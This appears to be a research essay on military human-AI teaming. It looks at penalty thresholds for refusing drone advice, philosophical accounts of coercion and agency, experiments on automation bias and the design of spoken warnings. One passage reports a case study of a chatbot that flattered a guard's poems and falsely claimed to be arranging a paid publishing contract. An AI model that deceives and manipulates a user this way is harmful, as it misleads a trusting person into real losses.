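With no penalty, the officer ignores the drone's advice whenever he thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. With a penalty of 50 for every refusal, he obeys unless he is more than 75 percent sure that the advice is wrong. Suppose he thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being right. Obeying has an expected loss of 70. Ignoring the advice has an expected loss of 30 plus the penalty, or 80, so he obeys advice that he thinks is probably mistaken. If the army punished only mistaken refusals, the expected loss from ignoring the advice would be 45, and he would follow his own judgment.

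Each extra point of penalty for refusing lowers the threshold by half a percentage point. This changes the decision only for officers whose estimates fall within that half-point, which may be why no single step seems to matter. After a hundred such steps, the threshold is zero. Even an officer who is certain that the drone is wrong then gains nothing by refusing, and with any heavier penalty he would do better to obey.

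This seems to give a sharp line where the penalty for refusing equals *W*, the harm from obeying wrong advice, but its position depends on the stakes. If obeying would get a whole squad killed, *W* is so large that an ordinary punishment hardly matters. The line also marks only the point beyond which the penalty outweighs the harm, and people sometimes refuse even then.

The threshold doesn't measure agency either. If the house may be full of children, so that *M* is 900 while *W* is still 100, and there is no penalty, the threshold is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if *W* and *M* are both 100 and the penalty is 80. Officers in these two situations would hold fire on the same evidence, but the first would be thinking of the children and the second largely of his punishment.

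If investigators always work out who was right, punishing only mistakes never brings the threshold to zero, because an officer who is certain that the drone is wrong expects no punishment. If investigators wrongly punished one correct refusal in ten, even an officer who was certain would face an expected punishment of a tenth of the penalty for refusing. A penalty of 1,000 would then bring the threshold to zero.

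### More than one scale

The model varies only the penalty and the stakes. It assumes throughout that the officer has his own estimate, but he needs time, evidence and some idea of how the drone works to form one.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that the operators of some air defense systems have only seconds to decide whether to authorize fire, which is too little time for any critical assessment of the target.

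The officer may also have no evidence except what the machine provides. Stanford FSI considers meaningful oversight plausible if people have independent inputs, but says it may be illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. If the officer's only view of the house is the drone's image, abolishing the penalty would raise the threshold to 0.5 but give him no new evidence.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Bode's group put together with 49 outside participants, defines agency as three capacities. A person must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the setting where it operates, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. The definition joins these with "and," so having plenty of time doesn't make up for a lack of understanding. It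 doesn't mention punishment, which presumably matters because it discourages people from using their capacity to act.

People can also lose agency without noticing. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months, it praised the poems, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent. When no agent came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The guard faced no penalty for ignoring the chatbot and could have stopped using it at any time, so it would belong near the harmless end of Probasco and Jang's spectrum.

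Ji writes about life-shaping decisions such as choosing a career, and the guard's case is extreme, but software that selects the options can also narrow people's choices in faster decisions. A lieutenant whose screen offers "strike" and "hold" might never think of hailing the house through a loudspeaker or waiting for a scout. He has fewer alternatives than he would without the screen, even though nobody has forbidden him anything.

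At least six things can vary: the consequences of refusing, time, independent information, understanding, awareness of being influenced, and the available alternatives. Suppose one lieutenant has an hour to decide, two scouts within sight of the house, and long experience with the drone, but will face a court-martial if he ignores its advice. A second lieutenant faces no penalty, but he has eight seconds and only the drone's picture. It isn't obvious which of them has more agency, and they don't seem to have exactly equal agency either. If they did, giving the first lieutenant one more minute would put him ahead, but the extra minute doesn't seem to settle which of them has more.

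The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with colors. Two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and there may be no answer to which is redder. A lieutenant who has eight seconds and only the drone's picture, and who also fears a court-martial, clearly has less agency than either of the other two. A single spectrum can represent that comparison, but not the one between the lieutenant with the scouts and the lieutenant with no penalty, unless someone first decides how much extra time would offset the threat of a court-martial.

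Medicine has had to decide where to draw this kind of line for patients. Walker (2014), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, describes the common view in that field, which comes from a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. On this view, a patient's action is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from controlling influences come in degrees. Beauchamp and Childress set the bar for autonomous choice where "normal choosers" can easily meet it. They chose that bar for a purpose, and an army could do the same without claiming to have found a natural boundary. It would need to set separate bars for time, information and the other conditions, since having plenty of one can't be relied on to make up for a lack of another.

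### Does a threatened person still choose?

The far end of Probasco and Jang's spectrum is a drone that threatens to shoot. Two classic accounts of fear imply that a soldier facing such a drone still has a choice.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counted an action as compelled only if its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind or other people carry him off by force. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm does contribute, because he moves his own arms. Nobody would throw cargo away for its own sake, but any sensible captain would do it to save his crew. Aristotle called such actions "mixed" and thought them closer to voluntary than involuntary. A lieutenant who hears "Cease fire or I shoot" and takes his finger off the trigger also performs a mixed action.

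Hobbes used Aristotle's example of the ship but went further, writing that the captain acts "very willingly" and could refuse. Liberty for Hobbes is the absence of external obstacles to movement, so a law leaves people at liberty to break it. Laws restrain people because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. In *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, Luban (2024) argues that Hobbes took this view largely from Aristotle, and defends it against the most common objections. On this view, agreements made under threat of violence are binding, and soldiers who agreed to serve under an armed drone only because they feared punishment would still have consented.

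Some philosophers still hold a version of it. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) names Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who measure a person's freedom by the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. The drone's threat leaves the lieutenant's finger free to move. But if the drone really would shoot, he can't both fire on the house and walk home afterwards, though he can do either one. Even a strictly physical account can therefore explain why a credible threat reduces his freedom.

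Under a threat, the lieutenant can still fire, so his beliefs about the house may affect what happens. If he is sure that the gunmen inside are about to kill his men, he may fire despite the threat. A drone that locked the squad's triggers would remove that option, and his beliefs would then make no difference to whether the rifle went off.

The lock seems to provide the sharp line that the penalties lacked, but only for one option. The lieutenant may still have grenades, and he can still call brigade and protest. A lock can also restrict him by degrees. Suppose its release code takes one second to enter, or two, or three. No single extra second turns the delay into a prohibition, but a code that takes an hour is useless in a firefight.

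It is also not clear that the locked rifle leaves him with less agency than the armed drone does. The lock takes away an option, but he isn't afraid for his life, and he can think and argue. Scott Anderson's *Coercion as enforcement* similarly contrasts his enforcement approach with theories that focus on pressure on a person's will. The lock stops him without pressuring his will, while the armed drone can both stop him and pressure his will.

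We can conclude that the threatened lieutenant made a choice without blaming him for it. Aristotle thought people deserve pardon when they do wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature." Kiener's article *Coercion* notes that someone who damages property under coercion is normally less blameworthy, or not blameworthy at all. The law sets its own thresholds for such excuses. But Aristotle also believed that no threat could excuse certain acts. He thought it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claimed to have been "forced" to kill his mother. Aristotle would probably have expected the lieutenant to die rather than obey a faulty drone that threatened to kill him unless he fired on the villagers.

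Aristotle also thought people could fall short of a free choice without being threatened. A person who doesn't know what he is doing, or to whom, acts involuntarily if he regrets it afterwards, like Merope, who mistook her son for an enemy. A lieutenant who killed villagers because a drone had labeled them gunmen might be in her position, unless he could easily have checked, since Aristotle would punish people for ignorance that is their own fault. Aristotle also distinguished voluntary action from choice, which requires deliberation, so what people do on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen. By that standard, an air defense operator who approves a shot within seconds may act voluntarily without making a choice.

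### Agency divided among people and machines

All these accounts start with one person and describe what a machine does to him. Bode thinks this leaves out too much. She argues that when people work with AI systems, they share the capacity to decide and act with those systems. She draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts "whoever or whatever takes part in the process" as a kind of actor. On this approach, agency arises from the relations between the person and the machine and from what they do together, rather than belonging to either one.

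Many contributions go into a single "hold fire" message. Someone labeled the training images, which helped define what an unarmed person looks like to the software. Engineers chose how confident the software must be before it sends an alert, and officers decided which units would receive one. The software then classified the people in the house, and the lieutenant decided whether to believe it. If the engineers had chosen a stricter setting, he might have received no message and had nothing to decide.

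The idea has supporters inside the armed forces. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study from the US Army War College Press, argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines, as well as speeding up existing procedures. In older systems, staffs collect and interpret information by hand, one step after another.

Bode presents distributed agency as a spectrum, with human agency at one end, machine agency at the other, and particular working practices in between. Practices can drift toward the machine end without anyone being threatened. The causes she lists are automation bias, more data than people can review, shortage of time, and the ambition to fight at machine speed. A soldier may thus have lost much of his agency before any message reaches him, which a scale of penalties would not show. Bode and three colleagues argue in *Ensuring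 the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) that agency therefore has to be built in at every stage, from before a system is developed to the review after its use. One participant in the AutoPractices Project warned that "at the use stage, it might be too late" if people don't exercise agency early.

The objection about red patches applies to the line itself, because practices can differ in several ways at once. The line may also suggest that people lose whatever machines gain, which isn't always true. When software finds civilians in hours of video that nobody had time to watch, for example, it gives a lieutenant a decision he would otherwise never have faced.

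A more serious worry is about responsibility. If agency lies in relations, it may seem that nobody in particular killed the villagers. Toni Erskine argues in *AI and the future of IR* (2024) that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires, and that blurring different kinds of agency erodes responsibility. Bode acknowledges that international law needs human beings to hold to account. She also warns of what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," in which a person takes the blame for a process he hardly controlled. This could easily happen to a lieutenant who fired because the software had marked a house as hostile.

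The two ways of thinking about agency can be reconciled if they answer different questions. Distributed agency helps to explain how a decision came about, including the parts that engineers and staff officers settled months earlier. Whether the lieutenant was deciding for himself depends on what he could understand, consider and change, which are the criteria in the AutoPractices definition. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that control is nominal if the people exercising it lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. She recommended letting users check a system's output against other sources and challenge it through channels that reach the people who built the system. Both measures would help the lieutenant who has only the drone's picture, if he had time to use them. They would help the lieutenant with the scouts much less, because he can already tell when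 the drone is wrong but faces a court-martial for acting on that knowledge.

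## How often do people follow machine advice that they are free to ignore?

Soldiers at the mild end of Probasco and Jang's spectrum can ignore the drone without penalty. Three groups of researchers have put people in roughly that position. Participants judged a target, or decided whom to sacrifice in a war, then received a machine's advice and could keep or change their answer without being punished. They followed the advice between 4 and 67 percent of the time, depending on the experiment and the way of counting.

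### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants practiced on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. After most of their answers, an adviser gave an opinion and they could change their answer.

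The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time whatever the description.

Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If the adviser was well tested, they switched most often for a human, but if it was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. People who got none of the practice aircraft right switched after more than 25 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect practice scores.

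Horowitz and Kahn focused on how people's existing knowledge of AI affected their response to its advice. Those with the least background switched about 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. But these rates don't show how often people were wrong to switch. The figure for those with the most background is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both AI quiz questions correctly.

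Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by matching the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) for the civilians.

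Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they seem to count trials in which the advice was right. The 516 cadet trials seem to include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. (Each of the 236 cadets had five such rounds, and the AI was the adviser in four of the nine conditions, which comes to about 524.) Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 870 trials with wrong advice, and it gives rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The rates double mainly because the denominator halves. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but halving the denominator alone raises the cadets' rate to 7.8 percent (20 out of 258).

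The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. It counts cadets as rejecting right advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. If half of the advice was right, both groups would have rejected right advice about nine times out of ten. The rate is probably this high because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone who already had the right answer, and whose adviser agreed, would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so it is weak evidence that either group was averse to algorithms.

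The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better established, but it isn't clear that military training explains it. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues think the gap matters little because the task doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but people's expectations of AI could still have changed in that time. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of timing, because the two groups have no year in common.

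The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft. The civilians identified 52 percent, and guessing would have given them 50. The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not account for it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training can reduce automation bias, but they also warn that the bias leads knowledgeable people into obvious errors.

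The experiment also couldn't test whether cadets would miss a threat because the AI had raised no alarm.

### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on a question that has no agreed answer, unlike whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, where an adviser may simply know better. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

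At the end, each cadet chose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from letting all the soldiers die, about six million people, to letting all the civilians die, about four million. The other three divided the deaths between the two groups. After choosing, the cadets read their assistant's recommendation to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. They chose again, read the opposite recommendation, to minimize civilian deaths, and chose a last time.

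After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The rate was 49 percent among those advised by the robot (20 of 41) and 48 percent among those advised by the human (10 of 21). The groups were so small that these results are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 returned to exactly their original answer.

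Cadets followed the human and robot advisers about equally often but described them differently. One cadet who had the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another wrote of his human adviser, "He's an idiot," but nobody doubted that the human advisers were capable of moral reasoning.

Tossell and colleagues had no group of cadets who answered the question again without advice. Some of the 30 cadets might have changed their answers anyway, because people's moral judgments drift. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), people rated the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. The correlation between their first and second ratings was about 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

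But drift is unlikely to explain most of the result. Cadets answered again right after reading the advice, so their views had little time to drift. Drift should also move answers in both directions, but nearly all the changes after the first recommendation were toward the option it favored. After the second, all 34 cadets who changed their answers moved toward protecting civilians.

The cadets may also have been responding to the survey itself, which is harder to rule out. Asking them the same question again, just after they had read an argument for one answer, may have suggested that the researchers expected a change. A group that read "this option causes the fewest deaths," with no adviser named, would help separate the effect of the argument from that of the adviser. Another group could have read the two recommendations in the opposite order. Because everyone read them in the same order,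 the 28 cadets who moved back may have found the second one persuasive, or they may have welcomed a reason to return to what they had thought all along.

The study also can't show what the three months contributed, because no cadet took advice from a robot he had just met.

### A drone strike from memory

An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found that people followed a machine's advice much more often. The researchers asked 135 students to imagine that they were controlling an armed drone. The students saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a checkmark for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to remember which mark it had.

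To get the students to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told the students that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so never firing wouldn't save everyone.

A humanoid robot then said whether it agreed. It had told the students that it could process such images, that it could be wrong, and that the decision was theirs. In fact it did not process the images, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the trials, whether or not the student was right. The student identified the target again, heard the robot's reaction, and decided whether to fire a missile.

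When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. They went against their first identification in 61.9 percent of decisions about whether to kill, for example by firing at a building where they had originally seen civilians. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their identification. Their first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance, after the robot disagreed.

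In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications and 66.7 percent of their decisions to kill. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because there are only two answers, so a robot that disagrees with someone who is right must be wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues had expected a more humanlike robot to be more persuasive. In the first experiment, some students sat in a room with the robot and others saw a life-sized projection of it, which made no detectable difference to their decisions. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen:

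- An animated humanoid, which talked and reacted to people's choices, reversed 67.9 percent of the identifications it disagreed with.
- A machine with cameras and no face, which spoke the same lines, reversed 68.9 percent.
- The same machine, giving its verdicts in a text box, reversed 65.1 percent.

Conversation thus added three or four percentage points, and a humanlike body added nothing. Most of the effect needed only a line of text.

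In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. This is mildly encouraging for the Thompson drone, because it suggests that soldiers who are unsure about a house would be easier to persuade not to fire than to fire. The finding is less relevant to C Company, whose men could see whom they were killing.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting. Few participants are likely to have had any experience of targeting, and all of them knew that nobody would die.

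### Why the rates differ so much

The highest rate, 67 percent, is about seventeen times the cadets' 3.9 percent, but much of this gap comes from the choice of denominator. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at trials in which the robot disagreed, while the 3.9 percent also covers trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The aircraft experiment gives very different rates depending on what one counts:

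| What is counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switches to wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| All switches, out of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| All switches, out of rounds where the adviser disagreed (estimate) | 28% | 46% |

The last row assumes that people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, as was nearly always true in the drone task. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts people half the time, so the rates in the last row are double those in the row above. Both rows also include correct advice, human advisers and harder rounds, so they don't measure automation bias. They are roughly comparable to what Holbrook and colleagues measured, and by that measure the civilians' 46 percent isn't far below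 the students' 58 percent.

Uncertainty probably explains some of the remaining difference. In the drone task, the mark had disappeared, so participants had to rely on memory. Students rated their confidence in their first answers at 55 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 66 among those who then kept their answers when the robot disagreed, and 49 among those who changed them.

In the easier aircraft rounds, by contrast, participants could see enough to work out the answer. But the ability to check may matter less than one would expect. In the nine-country study, participants switched only about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although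 the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75 percent of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, only 25 percent shut down the wrong engine.

Five practice rounds with feedback may have helped the people in the aircraft task by giving them some idea of how good they were. The students in the drone task had one practice trial, in which the robot agreed with them, and never learned whether any of their answers were right. They therefore had less reason to trust their memory of a checkmark than a West Point cadet had to trust his own judgment after identifying four aircraft out of five.

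The 48 percent in the study by Tossell and colleagues isn't directly comparable with the other rates, because it is a share of people, each facing one dilemma, and the others are shares of trials. Cadets counted as having changed their answer even if they moved only one step along the five options. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, the result can't show that anyone relied on the advice too much.

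### Updating or deferring?

A person who changes her answer because a better-informed colleague disagrees is still using her own judgment. If there are two possible answers and the adviser's mistakes are independent of hers, she should switch whenever the adviser is more likely to be right than she is.

Suppose a student in the drone task is right 72 percent of the time and the robot is right 80 percent of the time. The chance that the student is right and the robot wrong is 0.72 × 0.20, or 0.144. The chance of the reverse is 0.28 × 0.80, or 0.224. So when they disagree, the robot's answer is more likely to be right, with a probability of 0.224/(0.144 + 0.224), or about 61 percent. But if the robot is right only half the time, as it actually was, the student's answer still has a 72 percent chance of being right when they disagree, and she should keep it.

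The participants who switched chose badly, but their choice may have been sensible given what they believed. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5, on average, and their own at 2.85. Their error was to rate the robot so highly without ever having seen its record, which can fairly be called "overtrust". They may still have been deciding for their own reasons, since believing that the robot is better at the task is a reason to switch, even if the belief is false.

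Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person has looked at the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They think the strong form involves deference, which they define as treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own "simply because it comes from that agent." They accept that deference can be rational, particularly if a machine reliably outperforms people at something they can't verify.

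Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the experts couldn't know in advance which changes would help. If they had the same grounds for trusting the AI in all 67 cases, it would be odd to say that they surrendered their judgment only in the 38. The split is better evidence that they trusted the AI somewhat too much overall.

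An expert who learned about those results and kept switching just as often would be harder to defend. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point about autonomy. One mistake by a generally reliable machine needn't reduce anyone's trust in it, but if someone keeps deferring to it and trusting it as much as before while the mistakes accumulate, there is reason to doubt that they can still revise their beliefs.

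This suggests looking at why people switch as well as how often. People who treat advice as evidence should switch more often when the adviser is more reliable. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while comparable civilians made almost no distinction. In the nine-country study, among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI chose their switches better. About half of the switches made by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, which is what blind switching would achieve, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

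People who are updating their beliefs should also give weight to their own evidence. Participants in both drone experiments did so to some extent, since they were less likely to reverse a right answer than a wrong one. They also seem to have treated the robot's opinion as evidence. They became about 16 points more confident when it agreed with them, and 8 or 9 points less confident when it disagreed and they kept their answer. Someone who gave in only to end an argument would have no reason to become more confident when the robot agreed.

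The drone experiments gave participants no chance to discover that the machine's advice was worthless, so they couldn't test whether people would stop following it once they knew. The obvious next experiment would tell participants after each trial whether they or the machine had been right, and then make the machine less accurate. If they stopped following it, that would show they had been changing their judgments according to how reliable they thought it was. If they followed it as often as before, even when they could see it was wrong, the case for lost agency would be much stronger.

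Moral advice needs a different test. The cadets choosing between soldiers and civilians knew the death tolls before they read any recommendation, so the advice could change only how they weighed the facts they already had. If the first recommendation had convinced a cadet that the total number of deaths should decide the matter, that cadet had a reason to resist the second, but hardly any cadets resisted it.

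Fewer than 8 percent of the cadets explained their answers with anything like "I was just following the adviser," and most gave moral reasons. But the reasons changed along with the advice. Among cadets with the robot, 49 percent appealed to total deaths or the mission after the first recommendation and 22 percent after the second, while appeals to protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 percent. These explanations don't show whether the cadets thought again each time or found reasons to suit an answer they had already changed. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that when people's moral judgments shifted, reasoned changes of mind did not easily explain the shifts.

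Researchers could test whether the advice changed the cadets' beliefs by giving them a new dilemma a few weeks later, with no adviser. Cadets who had come to believe in minimizing total deaths should apply that principle without prompting. If the cadets went back to their old pattern, the advice probably influenced their earlier answers without changing their beliefs.

Even well-founded deference may be a problem when lives are at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the point of keeping a human in such decisions is to have someone who can justify them by the facts of the case. A lieutenant who sees signs that the drone is wrong, but fires because it is usually right, can't give that justification. But if the drone distinguishes civilians from gunmen more accurately than he does, a lieutenant who insists on his own judgment will kill more villagers, however good his reasons are.

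People who often follow advice may still be able to refuse it. A lieutenant, for example, may have accepted the drone's last hundred recommendations because they were all good. To find out whether he could refuse one, we would have to give him a recommendation that is plainly wrong, such as a label of "unarmed" on a man who is visibly shooting at his squad, and enough time to notice. Three-quarters of the pilots in the flight simulator failed a test of this kind, but that percentage alone doesn't show whether they had read their instruments and believed the checklist instead, or had never looked.

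## Does the form of a message change its force?

A Thompson drone could put the words "unarmed civilians, hold fire" on a lieutenant's screen or shout them over his radio. Probasco and Jang think that text might influence him only slightly and a loud voice more forcefully. That seems likely, but a message can be more effective without leaving him less free. The shout might work better only because he wasn't looking at his screen.

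Changing the form of the message could make him more likely to hold fire in at least four ways: he may notice it sooner, understand it better, believe it more readily, or find it more uncomfortable to refuse. These roughly follow a model of warnings in Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson's *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (2002), a review of experiments on product labels, signs and alarms. In that model, people act on a warning only if they pay attention to it, understand it, reconcile it with their attitudes and beliefs, and feel motivated to comply.

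A form that helps people notice and understand a message normally increases their agency, because they can't weigh a message they missed or misread. If the form also makes them believe the message more, that is reasonable when the form is a real sign of accuracy and a problem when it isn't. Form threatens agency most clearly when it makes refusing uncomfortable, because that discomfort has nothing to do with whether the message is right.

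Compliance rates alone can't show whether a message is harder to refuse or just easier to notice. Suppose that 40 out of 100 lieutenants notice a written message, 80 out of 100 notice a spoken one, and half of those who notice either message hold fire. Then 20 lieutenants hold fire because of the written message and 40 because of the spoken one, even though those who noticed the spoken message found it just as easy to refuse. Comparing only those who noticed doesn't fully solve the problem, because lieutenants who spot a line of text in a firefight may be calmer or more careful than those who notice only a shout.

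### Speech and print

Wogalter and colleagues report that adding a voice warning produced "a strong and reliable increase in compliance" in experiments published in 1991. The experiments compared this with conditions that had no voice warning, so any of the four effects could have caused the increase. The review gives reasons to credit the first two. Sound reaches people whichever way they are facing, which helps them notice the warning. Listeners also already know what words mean, whereas they have to learn what a tone means.

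The review recommends sound for short, simple messages when there is a lot to look at, and suggests using it to direct people to a visual warning. A drone could say "check your screen" to get the lieutenant's attention, then show him the house so that he has something to judge for himself.

More recent measurements suggest that speech makes people respond slightly faster. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings*, tested written warnings with and without a voice prompt in a flight simulator. Participants took an average of 1.42 seconds to respond to a steady message with a voice and 1.53 seconds without one. For a flashing message, the times were 1.43 and 1.65 seconds. Differences of this size are about what one would expect if the voice merely drew people's attention sooner. Because the test measured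 speed, it provides little evidence about whether a voice is harder to refuse.

People can also miss a spoken warning entirely. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic, its nose too high for the wings to hold it up, and everyone on board died. According to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012), the stall alarm sounded more than 70 times while the plane fell at up to 11,000 feet a minute. The alarm included a synthetic voice repeating "stall," but the pilots never mentioned it.

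French investigators questioned whether the pilots had heard the spoken stall warning, since they were under severe stress and had a lot to look at. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds. But the pilots may have heard the warning and not believed it. The shaking and the noise of the air could have convinced them that they were flying too fast, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. The stall warning also cut out when the measured airspeed fell very low, so pushing the nose down, which was the right response, could set it off again, and pulling the nose up could silence it. The investigators recommended adding a visual stall warning.

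Laboratory experiments confirm that busy people can fail to notice a sound. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (2015), Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues asked 15 engineering students to decide from cockpit instruments whether a plane could land, and to report any alarm tone they heard. All of the students had detected at least 95 percent of the alarms when they had nothing else to do, but they missed more than 31 percent when the landing decisions were difficult.

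Electrodes on the students' scalps recorded the usual early response to sound, but a later response associated with attention was much weaker. The students had apparently processed the alarms to some extent without becoming aware of them. The alarms lasted only a tenth of a second and were barely higher in pitch than the ordinary tones, so soldiers would probably notice a shout more often. But *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* cites similar findings from flight simulators and real flights.

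If the lieutenant kept firing after three spoken messages, someone who read the drone's log afterwards might therefore conclude that he had refused three times, though he may not have heard any of the messages.

### Loud and urgent voices

Designers can make a synthetic voice sound more urgent without changing its words. Weedon, Hellier and colleagues (2000), in *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, asked people to rate words spoken in an urgent, a non-urgent or a monotone style. They measured how the recordings differed acoustically and built the same differences into synthetic speech. People's ratings of the synthetic words differed as predicted.

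Wording also affects how urgent a warning seems. Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) cite several studies in which people judged "danger" to be more urgent than "attention." In *Comparing Speech and Nonspeech Warnings*, Edworthy, Walters and colleagues found no significant overall difference in urgency between spoken warnings and other sounds.

A voice that sounds urgent doesn't necessarily get a faster response. In *The Relation Of Vocal Emotions And Gender To Convey Urgency*, Arrabito had 52 people track a target on a screen and press a matching button when they heard one of six cockpit words, such as "climb" or "gear." In his preliminary results, people responded fastest on average to an emotional voice, but the difference from a monotone and a whisper wasn't statistically significant. Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) describes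 a later experiment in which people responded fastest to urgent and monotone voices, with no difference reported between the two. Wogalter and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people did respond faster to more urgent tones.

In all these experiments, people only had to rate a sound or react to it. They had no reason to resist, so the results don't show whether an urgent voice would persuade a lieutenant who wanted to keep firing.

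Urgency can also carry information. Suppose the lieutenant thinks there is an even chance that the house contains only civilians. If the drone uses its urgent voice in 80 percent of the cases where there are only civilians and in 20 percent of the others, hearing that voice should raise his estimate to 80 percent. If it uses the urgent voice every time, the tone shouldn't change his estimate. A lieutenant who doesn't know how the designers set the voice may trust the tone more than he should.

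How urgent a real alarm sounds often doesn't match how important it is. Arrabito also studied the warning sounds in the Canadian CH-146 Griffon helicopter, and pilots reported that the most urgent-sounding ones were the least important. He said anesthesiologists have the same problem with operating room alarms.

False alarms, by contrast, make people believe warnings less. Giraudet and colleagues describe this "cry-wolf effect" and add that many pilots react to an alarm by looking for a way to silence it before they consider what it means. A pilot who switches off an alarm because he can't stand it exercises agency in one sense, but he hasn't decided how to respond to the danger. Soldiers might likewise mute a drone that shouted all the time, even when its warning was correct.

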